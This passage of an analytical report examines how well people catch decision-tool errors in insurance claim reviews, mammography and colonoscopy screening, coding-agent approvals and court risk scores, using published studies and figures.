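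The researchers counted how often the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one, where a right answer meant being on the correct side of 25%, a threshold used in genetic testing. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the time limit and 19 of 280 without it. In those cases, the estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it. Participants also generally moved further towards the AI's estimates under time pressure. With so few cases, the experiment could easily have missed a change in how often right answers became wrong. The counts are also shares of all assessments, not of the AI's errors, so they cannot be converted directly into a catch rate.

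The AI also partly offset the effect of time pressure. Under the time limit, the average error grew from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points without the AI and from 11.7 to 12.2 with it, and chance could explain the second increase. A deployer might reasonably conclude that hurried staff with this AI do better than unhurried staff without it. Rosbach and colleagues caution that time pressure in hospitals usually comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown.

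*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* comes closer to measuring a catch rate. Participants answered on their own, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer, under three levels of time pressure. When the system was wrong, more pressure made them less accurate, but it did not make them significantly more likely to accept the system's mistakes. They seem to have caught fewer errors mainly because they had worked out the right answer less often themselves. This matches the model, in which time helps people find errors but does not change how much they trust the tool. The evidence is weak, though, because the system gave only two wrong answers at each level of pressure.

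In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people under time pressure over-relied on the AI more when its advice came first than in the other arrangements. People without time pressure did not show this difference. Experiments that ask for an independent answer before showing the AI's advice may therefore understate the effect of time pressure on over-reliance in the workplace.

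Some findings suggest that more time can make people worse at catching the AI's errors. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which people with more time were more likely to abandon their own decision and accept the AI's. If its advice was wrong, the extra time would have lowered the catch rate. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer to decide, yet they tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong. Although this was only a trend, it is a problem for the model, which assumes that a deployer can improve accuracy by paying for more review time. People may use some of the extra time to reconsider a correct answer and reject it.

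A tool can also save time by making errors easier to find. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for checking whether a case meets the requirements for a default judgment, which a court enters against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The assistant pointed reviewers to passages in the documents. Reviewers who had it were 24% to 34% faster and also more accurate. In the illustration, such a tool reduces τ. If τ falls from 30 seconds to 20, the deployer with L = $100 cuts its review from 64 seconds to 51, and its residual error falls from 0.6% to 0.4%.

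A tool may not help even when people have enough time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), participants wrote essays, some with access to an AI chatbot. Those who had the chatbot from the start did better than those who began alone when time was short, but tended to do worse when there was enough time. A pilot run under generous deadlines could therefore underestimate how much a tool helps hurried staff.

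Together, these studies moderately support the assumption that reviewers catch fewer errors when they have less time, but they hardly support the exact formula. None tests enough different review times to estimate τ. The model is useful for showing how motives, adoption and review time can be linked, but not for predicting the catch rate in a particular workplace.

### Medicare Advantage insurers

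Medicare Advantage is a private alternative to Medicare, the American public health insurance for people over 65. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer keeps whatever it does not spend on care. Doctors must ask the insurer to approve many treatments in advance, which is called prior authorization.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examines how the three largest of these insurers handled such requests. The staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna. They focused on post-acute care, which patients receive after leaving hospital. This care is expensive. In 2022 an average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost about $14,650 under traditional Medicare, compared with about $1,900 for 30 days of home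 visits.

UnitedHealthcare considered two tools in early 2021. The first, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, pointed doctors and nurses to important evidence in a request. In the company's tests, it shortened the average review by six to ten minutes. Reviewers still had to verify the evidence, and according to the meeting minutes of the committee that approved the tool, it was never a valid reason to approve or deny a case.

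The second tool sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed a human reviewer. According to minutes from April 2021, tests had produced "faster handle times" and more denials. The company said the denials rose because reviewers had found evidence for denial that the original review had missed. The committee tentatively approved the tool a month later. The subcommittee's staff point out that clinicians using the model denied more requests, and that the document does not show the model making those decisions for them.

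More denials in less time could mean that the tool helped reviewers find real problems faster, as the assistant for default judgments did. It could also mean that the tool drew their attention to reasons for denial and they looked less hard for reasons to approve. To tell these apart, someone outside the company would have to check whether the denied requests met Medicare's rules.

UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for all types of care hardly changed, going from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022. The picture differs between insurers and types of facility:

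| Denial rate, 2019 and 2022 | Skilled nursing | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4%, 12.6% | 43.6%, 71.4% | 53.7%, 83.7% |
| Humana | 7.1%, 6.3% | 55.4%, 51.3% | 57.3%, 61.4% |
| CVS | 18.8%, 19.7% | 39.3%, 48.1% | 61.7%, 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare's new tools were not the only change that could explain its increase. In 2021 it began moving its post-acute reviews to naviHealth, a company that its parent had bought the year before. The pandemic had also disrupted requests and the rules for approving them. The other two insurers' records show why timing alone is weak evidence of a tool's effect. Humana's denial rate for long-term hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed the cost of these hospitals, and the staff found no documents linking the rise to predictive technology. CVS invested heavily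 in automation, but its overall denial rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable.

All three insurers told the subcommittee that their automated systems could only approve requests and that people made every final denial. CVS acknowledged that its reviewers could see the systems' recommendations, but said it had not directed them to read the recommendations or base decisions on them. One UnitedHealthcare presentation described naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, as determining the best placement for a patient. The company said this was an error if it implied that the algorithm decided on admissions.

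The staff concede that their data cannot separate decisions due to predictive technology from those due to human discretion, but they call the pattern troubling in either case. The distinction is essential to the question of oversight because a reviewer who follows a wrong recommendation has failed as an overseer, while one who follows the company's strict policy may be doing what the employer wants. The documents also do not give the time per review before and after denials increased, so they cannot confirm that shorter reviews caused the increase.

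Later figures suggest that little has improved. In June 2026, the health department's inspector general published data on requests from June 2024. UnitedHealthcare denied 12.9% of requests for skilled nursing facilities, slightly more than in 2022, and reversed 99.7% of the denials that patients or their doctors appealed. A reversal rate this high suggests that the first review missed a lot, although people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so most of the other denials may have been correct.

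In April 2025, Medicare's regulator decided not to adopt proposed limits on insurers' use of AI. Senators wrote to UnitedHealthcare in October 2025 and July 2026 to ask whether it still barred AI from making final denials. Even a ban on fully automated denials would not specify how long a person must spend on each one.

### Which errors an insurer wants to catch

The model treats all errors alike, but an insurer can make two kinds. It pays for care it did not owe when it wrongly approves a request, while the patient bears most of the loss from a wrong denial unless someone appeals. In 2022, patients appealed fewer than one in ten denials by Medicare Advantage insurers. An insurer that thinks only of its own costs therefore wants overseers to look hard for wrong approvals but has little reason to pay them to look for wrong denials.

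The difference can be large, according to CVS internal figures published by the subcommittee. In October 2022, the company estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 hospital and facility admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 each. It also estimated that denying 225,000 such admissions had saved $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each. On these averages, having a person review a request saves more than it costs when the chance of a denial exceeds about 0.7%. These figures cover all of the company's insurance plans, and borderline requests may cost less than average.

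CVS had already run into this trade-off in 2019, when it tested a model that would approve admissions automatically, running it on past requests at two settings. At the setting meant to maximise savings, the model wrongly approved 1.5% of Medicare Advantage requests and would have saved the company about $3.6 million. At the setting meant to maximise automatic approvals, it wrongly approved 2.1% and would have lost the company more than $400,000. CVS came to focus on the first setting, though it told the subcommittee that it kept trying to approve more requests automatically.

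CVS counted an approval as wrong if its own staff thought the request should have been denied. If those staff were too strict, some of the approvals counted as wrong were correct. By this measure, the model erred in 5.2% of post-acute admissions and 0.5% of acute hospital admissions. CVS's planners suggested automatically approving only 2% of post-acute requests, compared with 12.2% of Medicare Advantage admissions overall. CVS did not use the model until May 2023, and then only for skilled nursing facilities.

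Here the financial motive led to more human review of expensive requests, so profit-seeking deployers do not always hurry their reviewers. An overseer at such an insurer might catch most wrong approvals but few wrong denials. A laboratory experiment that rewards people equally for catching either kind of error would not reproduce this imbalance.

Workload can still become a problem. In January 2019, CVS expected its Medicare Advantage division to receive 16% more requests for surgery and other procedures that year, and planned to cut the clinical team from 242 people to 220. Without automation, each reviewer would have had about 28% more requests. If the tools approved enough requests automatically, reviewers could have spent as long as before on each remaining case, but those cases would probably have been harder on average.

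### The 1.2-second reviews at Cigna

Cigna doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, according to reporting that the company disputes. They reportedly signed claims in batches, so the average does not describe someone reading a file for 1.2 seconds. In the illustration, a review that short would catch about 4% of errors.

A very short review can make sense if the tool is accurate enough. The deployer with L = $100 would skip the review if fewer than 0.6% of the tool's recommendations were wrong. The published records do not show whether Cigna's tool was that accurate.

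Wrong denials may instead cost the insurer nothing, or even save it money. Suppose a claim is worth $200, 5% of patients appeal, every appeal against a wrong denial succeeds, and handling an appeal costs $100. The insurer saves $200 in 95% of cases and spends an extra $100 in the other 5%, so it gains an average of $185 per wrong denial. L is then negative, and the model gives a review time of zero. If doctors still spend time on the claims, the reason would have to be the law, their professional standards or the insurer's concern for its reputation.

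A regulator could change this by fining the insurer for wrong denials. If the fine were $300 for each wrong denial, L would rise to $115, and at an error rate of 5% a review of about 68 seconds would save the insurer money. If the regulator detected only one wrong denial in ten, the expected fine would be $30, and the insurer would still do best with no review.

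## When users choose the cases

A deployer's staff may decide which cases to use a decision tool on. That complicates any *field evaluation*, a study of a tool in real use by the staff who normally make the decisions. If doctors use a tool mainly for easy cases, those cases will mostly turn out well whether or not the tool helps.

Let A be 1 for cases where staff use the tool and 0 for the others, and let Y(1) and Y(0) now stand for a case's outcomes with and without the tool. A researcher who compares the two sets of cases gets

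E[Y(1) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1] + (E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0])

The first term on the right is the tool's effect on the cases where staff used it. The part in brackets is how much the two sets of cases would have differed if nobody had used the tool. Researchers can't observe this difference directly, because they never see how a case decided with the tool would have gone without it.

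### Radiologists who switched viewers

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) faced this problem on a large scale in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Their study, PRAIM, covers 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In the German programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist in a "consensus conference", which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

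The tool, Vara MG, is a program for viewing mammograms that has two AI functions. The first tags scans as "normal" if the AI rates them clearly harmless. The second, a "safety net", covers scans the AI rates highly suspicious. The radiologist first reads such a scan without help, and if she judges it harmless, the program shows an alert, marks the suspicious area and prompts her to reconsider. The program shows no AI result for the scans in between.

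Radiologists could open each scan in either the AI viewer or their usual one. The AI group is the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, and the other 201,079 form the control group. Because the software scored every scan in the background, Eisemann and colleagues know which scans in the control group it would have tagged. It tagged 59.4% of scans in the AI group as normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

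Radiologists produced much of that gap by choosing which scans to read in the AI viewer. They could see the tags in the list of waiting scans before choosing a viewer, and the AI viewer had a separate tab for reading the normal-tagged scans in quick succession. In feedback sessions, some radiologists said they read all of these in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual program for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues call this a "reading behavior bias". They had not expected it, and it was severe enough that they had to change their planned analysis.

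Radiologists had practical reasons for choosing when to use the AI viewer. Their markings did not display properly across different viewers, so a consensus conference ran more smoothly if everyone had used the same one. For much of the study, the AI viewer also lacked a function that enlarges all four images at once, which is useful for suspicious scans. The selection could therefore arise even if nobody distrusted the AI. As a result, some radiologists used the tool where it saved them time and left it off where the safety net might have caught their mistakes. The developers in METR's study withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, which likewise hid part of the tool's effect.

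### What the adjustment changed

Before any adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group. They also recalled more women in the AI group, 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. On those figures, using the AI leads to slightly more detected cancers and many extra false alarms.

However, the control group contained more of the suspicious scans. A simple correction is to weight both groups' results as if 56.7% of their scans were tagged normal, the share in the whole study. Among scans without the tag, radiologists found 15.7 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 12.5 in the control group. Among scans with the tag, they found very few in either group. The second and fifth rows of the table below show the corrected results. The third and sixth rows show the study's own adjusted results, which also account for who read the scans.

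| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, same share of normal tags | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| Cancers found, full adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, same share of normal tags | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| Recalls, full adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Correcting for the tags alone widens the gaps in both cancer detection and recalls. The radiologists' choice of scans therefore hid part of the gain in detection, but it cannot explain the extra recalls. These recalls disappear only when the analysis also adjusts for the radiologists, which suggests that those who used AI most already tended to recall more women. Their sites may also have differed. In the earlier notation, selection of cases (k) made the AI group look worse at finding cancer, and selection of overseers (o) made it look better.

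For the full adjustment, Eisemann and colleagues used overlap weighting. They first estimated e, the probability that a particular set of radiologists would use the AI viewer to read a scan with a particular tag. Each scan read with AI gets a weight of 1 − e, and each scan read without it gets a weight of e. Suppose two radiologists use AI for 90 of 100 normal-tagged scans. Those 90 scans count 0.1 each and the other ten count 0.9 each, so each group has a total weight of 9. Two radiologists who use AI for 50 of the 100 contribute a total weight of 25 to each group, so they influence the result more, while those who always or never use AI don't influence it at all.

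The adjusted result, 17.6% more cancers found, therefore applies to radiologists who used the AI for some scans and not for others. It is weak evidence about radiologists who refused to use the AI viewer at all, and they would have to use it if a hospital made it compulsory.

The tag is also a coarse measure of how suspicious a scan is. Of the scans without a normal tag, 3.7% in the AI group were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net, compared with 3.3% in the control group. If scans read by the same radiologists differed in this way, the adjustment would still overstate the AI's benefit somewhat. Adding the women's age, breast density and screening history to the analysis did not change the 17.6% result. Eisemann and colleagues also tested the method on a placebo intervention, where a sound adjustment should find no effect. It found a difference of 0.8%, with a confidence interval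 from −9.9% to +11.6%. That interval is wide enough to allow a bias of several per cent in either direction, although they took the result as a sign that no bias was left. The interval for the main result runs from 5.7% to 30.8%, so some gain in detection is still likely.

The research team included employees of the company that makes Vara MG. The anonymised data are public, so others can repeat the analysis.

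### Alerts and normal tags

In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, a little under half. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of the cancers found in that group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. That assumes the safety net did not make their first reading less careful, the same assumption that made early results for older mammography software look too good. In this study, the assumption can be checked against the control group. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, and the adjusted difference in detection rates between the groups is 1.0 per 1,000, so less careful reading cannot have cancelled much of the benefit.

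Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and nobody yet knows how often they were right. Each rejected alert may have been a false alarm or a cancer that the radiologist dismissed. Only the women's health over the following two to three years can show which.

The tool's other kind of error is tagging a scan "normal" when it shows a cancer. This is more worrying because the tag may encourage the radiologist to move on. Radiologists in the AI group spent a median of 16 seconds on normal-tagged scans, 30 seconds on scans with no AI opinion and 99 seconds on safety-net scans. The software could not record times in the control group. Harmless scans are probably quicker to read anyway, so the 16-second median does not prove that the tag made radiologists hurry.

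Among the normal-tagged scans, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 scans with AI (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 without it (0.23 per 1,000). If cancer was equally common in both sets, the catch rate for the tool's misses was only about 55% as high among radiologists using AI as among those who could not see the tag. But the figures are unadjusted and rest on 45 cancers, and a gap this large is at the edge of what chance could produce. Radiologists may also have moved a normal-tagged scan to their usual viewer when something about it concerned them, which would have put more cancers in the control group.

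Other counts suggest that radiologists did not simply accept the tag. They sent 5.2% of normal-tagged scans to a consensus conference in the AI group and 5.1% in the control group, and they recalled slightly more of these women in the AI group. But among untagged scans, they recalled far more women in the AI group than in the control group, so the tag may have made them slightly less likely to recall women whose scans were tagged normal.

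Even if the tag did cause misses, the alerts outweighed them. At the control group's rate, radiologists would have found about 36 cancers among the normal-tagged scans in the AI group. They found 20, about 16 fewer, but 204 cancers were diagnosed after radiologists accepted an alert. An overseer can thus become worse at catching one kind of error while decisions improve overall. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would happen if nobody read the normal-tagged scans. Radiologists would have 56.7% fewer scans to read, and the adjusted detection rate would still be 16.7% higher than without AI, but the cancers that radiologists found in 20 women despite the tag would have been missed.

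More than half of the additional cancers were still confined to the milk ducts. Detection of these cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that chance could explain. As with the older software, the gain for patients may therefore be smaller than the gain in detection. The radiologists were also new to the tool, and their habits could change as they get used to it.

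### The Swedish trial

In the MASAI trial in Sweden, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read a scan, and it marked suspicious areas for them. Random assignment meant that radiologists could not keep difficult scans out of the AI group, so the bracketed term in the formula above should be close to zero.

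*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that radiologists in the trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%, with 44.2% less reading work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the final results, which add interval cancers, those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

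Interval cancers make it possible to calculate how many of the known cancers screening found:

sensitivity = cancers found / (cancers found + interval cancers)

With AI, sensitivity was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%, compared with the trial's figure of 73.8% without it. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Sensitivity rose mostly because radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening. Interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, a difference that chance could easily produce, so most of the extra cancers would not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may have spared some women harder treatment and led others to have treatment they did not need.

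The Swedish result supports the adjustment in the German study. Its 29% increase (confidence interval 9% to 51%) is compatible with the adjusted German figure of 17.6%, whereas the unadjusted German gain was only about 8%. The agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, because the two studies used different ways of working. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against using its own average of MASAI and two similar studies, because those studies addressed different questions.

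In the trial, the tool cut the work nearly in half without any sign of worse decisions. But like the large field studies of older mammography software, the trial does not show how often people caught the AI's mistakes. Randomising women also does not remove the selection of sites, because the screening service had agreed to take part.

### Colonoscopy in trials and in routine use

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the live video, and the doctor decides whether to remove them. Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues (2024) combined 44 randomised trials of this software, covering 36,201 cases. According to the summary of their results in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it. In some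 of the trials, doctors examined the same patient twice in a row to check for adenomas missed the first time. They had missed 16.1% of adenomas with the software and 35.3% without it.

Results in routine use have been less impressive. A pragmatic trial at Stanford, led by Uri Ladabaum and published in 2023, found no improvement in detection when doctors had the software in everyday practice. At another centre, doctors switched it on in only 52.1% of colonoscopies, and those who were better at finding adenomas switched it on more often.

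If the software raises detection by 8 percentage points when it is on, and it is on in 52.1% of examinations, the centre as a whole should expect a rise of only about 4 points. Who uses it matters as well. The following figures are invented, and they assume that weaker doctors have more to gain:

| | Adenomas found without the tool | Adenomas found with the tool | Share of examinations with the tool on |
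|---|---|---|---|
| Strong doctor | 50% | 52% | 80% |
| Weaker doctor | 30% | 40% | 20% |

Both doctors see the same number of patients. A randomised trial would find that the tool raises detection from 40% to 46%, or by 6 points. A manager who compared the hospital before and after it bought the tool would see a rise from 40% to 41.8%. Most of this 4.2-point gap arises because the doctors don't always use the tool. If each used it half the time, the rise would be 3 points. The rest arises because the doctor who gains least uses it most. The hospital would need more than 11,000 colonoscopies in each period to detect a rise of 1.8 points reliably, so it would probably report that the tool made no difference.

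An analyst at the same hospital might instead compare examinations with the tool on to those with it off. She would find adenomas in 49.6% of the first group and 34% of the second, and credit the tool with the difference of nearly 16 percentage points, though most of it is due to the strong doctor. The same tool, used by the same doctors, could thus appear to have no benefit, some benefit or a very large one.

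Some evidence supports the assumption that weaker doctors benefit, but not that they benefit more. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools randomised trials with such doctors and reports a gain in adenoma detection. If these doctors are also more likely to leave the software off, a hospital misses part of the benefit it paid for.

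The gap between trials and routine use might instead arise because doctors behave differently when they are watched. However, doctors in both groups of a trial know that researchers are counting the adenomas they find. If this makes them search harder in both groups, they miss fewer adenomas without the software and leave less for it to add, so trials should show a smaller gain than routine use does.

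Observation can inflate the gain only if it affects the two groups differently. It might, because doctors can see whether the software is on. A doctor may search harder when it is, or take its marks more seriously because a researcher will see whether she ignored them. Soleymanjahi and colleagues list as a limitation that the software could not be hidden from doctors. They also found that examinations with the software took hardly any longer, which is some evidence that doctors were not searching much harder with it.

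Another trial suggests that both explanations are incomplete. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, researchers randomly assigned 497 patients at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada to a colonoscopy with or without AI. Experienced doctors found adenomas in 38.4% of patients with AI and 37.7% without it. The doctors could not choose their cases and knew they were in a trial, yet the software barely changed their adenoma detection. The patients, the particular software or the doctors' experience may be the reason. The result may also be due to chance, since a trial of this size cannot rule out a gain of 8 or 9 points. With AI, the doctors did find more sessile serrated lesions, which are flat growths that are easy to overlook.

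Reviews that pool the trials disagree about whether the software helps detect those flat growths. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combined 48 trials and found that two products may improve detection of flat growths. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* contrasts this with another analysis of 48 trials, in which no product significantly improved detection of flat growths or advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind. In the 44 trials, doctors found advanced growths in 12.7% of patients with the software and 11.5% without it, a much smaller gain than for adenomas in general. Current clinical guidance makes no firm recommendation for or against routine use.

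Selective use is a plausible reason why hospitals see less benefit than was found in trials, and simple arithmetic shows that its effect could be large. Observation is a less plausible reason, because it requires the extra assumption that doctors respond to being watched mainly when the software is on. Neither can explain a disappointing result in a randomised trial, but some such results would be expected anyway if the benefit varies between products and patients.

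### Programmers who stop approving each step

People who use a coding agent, software that writes and runs code for them, choose which of its actions to check. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

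Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops. The first trend therefore does not necessarily mean that overseers lost interest. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of method: new users check each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

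How much an overseer loses by giving up step-by-step approval depends on how well that approval worked. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action. Most of those actions were probably safe, so the high approval rate does not by itself show that users were approving carelessly. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, though the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

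On these figures, a user who turns approval off would give up a check that catches about one dangerous command in seven. If she watches the agent's work and stops more than one in seven dangerous commands in time, her oversight has improved. She may also put her attention where it does more good, such as on plans. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions.

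The testers, however, were professionals Anthropic had hired through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. Programmers working on their own code may check a command more carefully if it could delete a month of work, or they may be so used to approving requests that they check less. Anthropic also sells the product and used the result to argue for fewer approval requests.

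The interruptions also don't prove that experienced users catch more errors. When Anthropic sorted the reasons for them, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had nothing to do with mistakes. For example, some users had received enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more guidance and give more occasions to interrupt. An interruption can also come too late, after the agent has carried out the command. In separate data from customers who build their own software on its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the agents' actions were irreversible.

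Selection could produce both trends without anyone changing their habits. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. To reach 750 sessions in that time, someone had to start about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have preferred automatic approval from the beginning, while more cautious users may have started fewer sessions or stopped using the agent. Following the same users over time would distinguish this selection effect from a change in habits.

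Programming is also unusually easy to supervise from a distance, as Anthropic acknowledges. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works before releasing it. A doctor who stopped checking individual recommendations would have no such test and might learn of a mistake only when the patient fell ill.

In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing the approval requests with an automated check by default on most plans. Users who never change their settings no longer approve each action, so a later rise in automatic approval would be weak evidence of what overseers choose.

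## Courts: tools given to people who did not choose them

American judges who work with risk scores rarely chose them. A legislature or court administration usually introduced the scores, and judges kept the power to decide each case. Unlike an insurer that buys software to clear claims faster, legislators mostly wanted judges to decide differently, and in particular to jail fewer people. Courts therefore show how people oversee a tool that someone else wants them to follow.

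### Why states adopted the scores

Virginia piloted a risk score for sentencing in the late 1990s and introduced it statewide in 2002. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), an earlier reform had lengthened sentences for violent crime and made people convicted of felonies serve at least 85% of their term. Legislators worried about overcrowded prisons and jails, so they asked the state's sentencing commission for a score that would identify the 25% of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk, whom judges could then "divert" to a lighter sentence such as probation. Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders, to allow longer sentences for those at high risk.

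McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, traces Kentucky's use of risk scores for defendants awaiting trial back to 1976. Judges used the scores inconsistently. In 2011, after a decade of growing jail and prison populations had strained the budget, the legislature required judges to consider the score. It also made release without money bail the default for all defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could depart from the default by giving a court officer a reason over the phone, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

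Kentucky's 2011 risk score was based on a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. A defendant with another case pending (7 points), earlier misdemeanour convictions (2), a history of drug or alcohol abuse (2) and no verified local address (2) scored 13, the top of the moderate range. An earlier felony conviction would have added a point and made him high-risk, so the default would no longer have applied.

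### Sentencing in Virginia

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that Virginia's judges changed their sentences in response to the score but systematically departed from it. Introducing the score brought no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

In a 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac compared nonviolent offenders on either side of the cut-off for recommending diversion. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Since the two groups were otherwise nearly alike, the recommendation probably caused the difference. Judges diverted fewer than half of the people who qualified, ranging from about 20% for the strictest judges to almost 70% for the most lenient.

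Across the state, judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, and the two changes cancelled out. The share of eligible offenders whom judges diverted went from 34% to 33%, and the share they sent to prison or jail went from 81% to 82%.

Many of the departures concerned young people. They reoffend more often than older people, so they get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After the reform, young defendants' risk of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had always followed the score, it would have risen by 15 points. In the 2024 version, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that strict adherence to the score would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young defendants' sentences.

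If sentencing is meant only to prevent crime, these overrides wasted some of the information in the score. But Lurie and Mulligan's objection to judging such decisions by predictive accuracy alone also applies here.

Judges' discretion also had less defensible effects. In the courts that responded most to the score, racial disparities grew, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. Judges lost little information by departing from the score, since even Stevenson and Doleac's own model explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Judges seem to have used the official score less over time.

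### Bail in Kentucky

Kentucky's reform made waiving money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. In Stevenson's study of the reform, which the 2018 brief summarises, the share of these defendants who went free before trial rose from 63% to 67%, then fell below its pre-reform level within a couple of years. It would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default. The median judge waived money bail for only 37% of these defendants, overruling the default about two-thirds of the time.

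The Intercept (2020) reports a larger change, with releases without posting bail rising by 13 percentage points in the first months. The two figures are compatible because people can also leave jail by paying bail, and some of the defendants whom judges now released without money bail would probably have paid it.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the same reform to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction, which usually come together. Kentucky calculated the score the same way from March 2011 to June 2013, but the default recommendation took effect only in June 2011. A change in decisions after that date could therefore come from the recommendation rather than from new information about the defendant.

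Albright first compared defendants on either side of the line between scores of 13 and 14. After the reform, judges waived money bail 12.7 percentage points more often for those just below the line. The recommendation doesn't explain all of that gap, because judges also heard the word "moderate" instead of "high" for defendants below the line, and fewer of those defendants had felony convictions. Both differences existed before the reform, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves about 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of roughly 40% over the 16% rate among defendants who scored 14.

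This estimate could still be too high, because officers did not have to tell judges the risk level before the reform. Albright estimates that judges used the risk level in about 80% of cases even then. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she concludes that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the line.

She explains the effect by blame. In a simplified form of her model, a judge sets money bail when

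q × B > d × J

Here q is the probability that the defendant will miss court or be rearrested if released without money bail, and B is the blame the judge would then face. The probability that the defendant cannot pay and stays in jail is d, and J is how bad jailing someone is for the judge. With invented values of q = 20%, B = 10, d = 50% and J = 3, the left side (qB) is 2 and the right side (dJ) is 1.5, so the judge sets money bail. Now the legislature recommends release. If the defendant is rearrested, the judge can point to the law, so B falls to 7. The left side drops to 1.4, and the judge waives money bail even though her estimate of the defendant's risk has not changed.

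The results fit this account, but they also fit two others. Judges who overruled the default had to give a reason, and even a small extra effort can reduce overrides, as it reduced corrections among Beck and colleagues' volunteers. Some judges may also have thought they should do what the legislature asked. For oversight studies, all three explanations imply that people may follow a recommendation more without trusting the prediction more.

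### Whether the overrides were right

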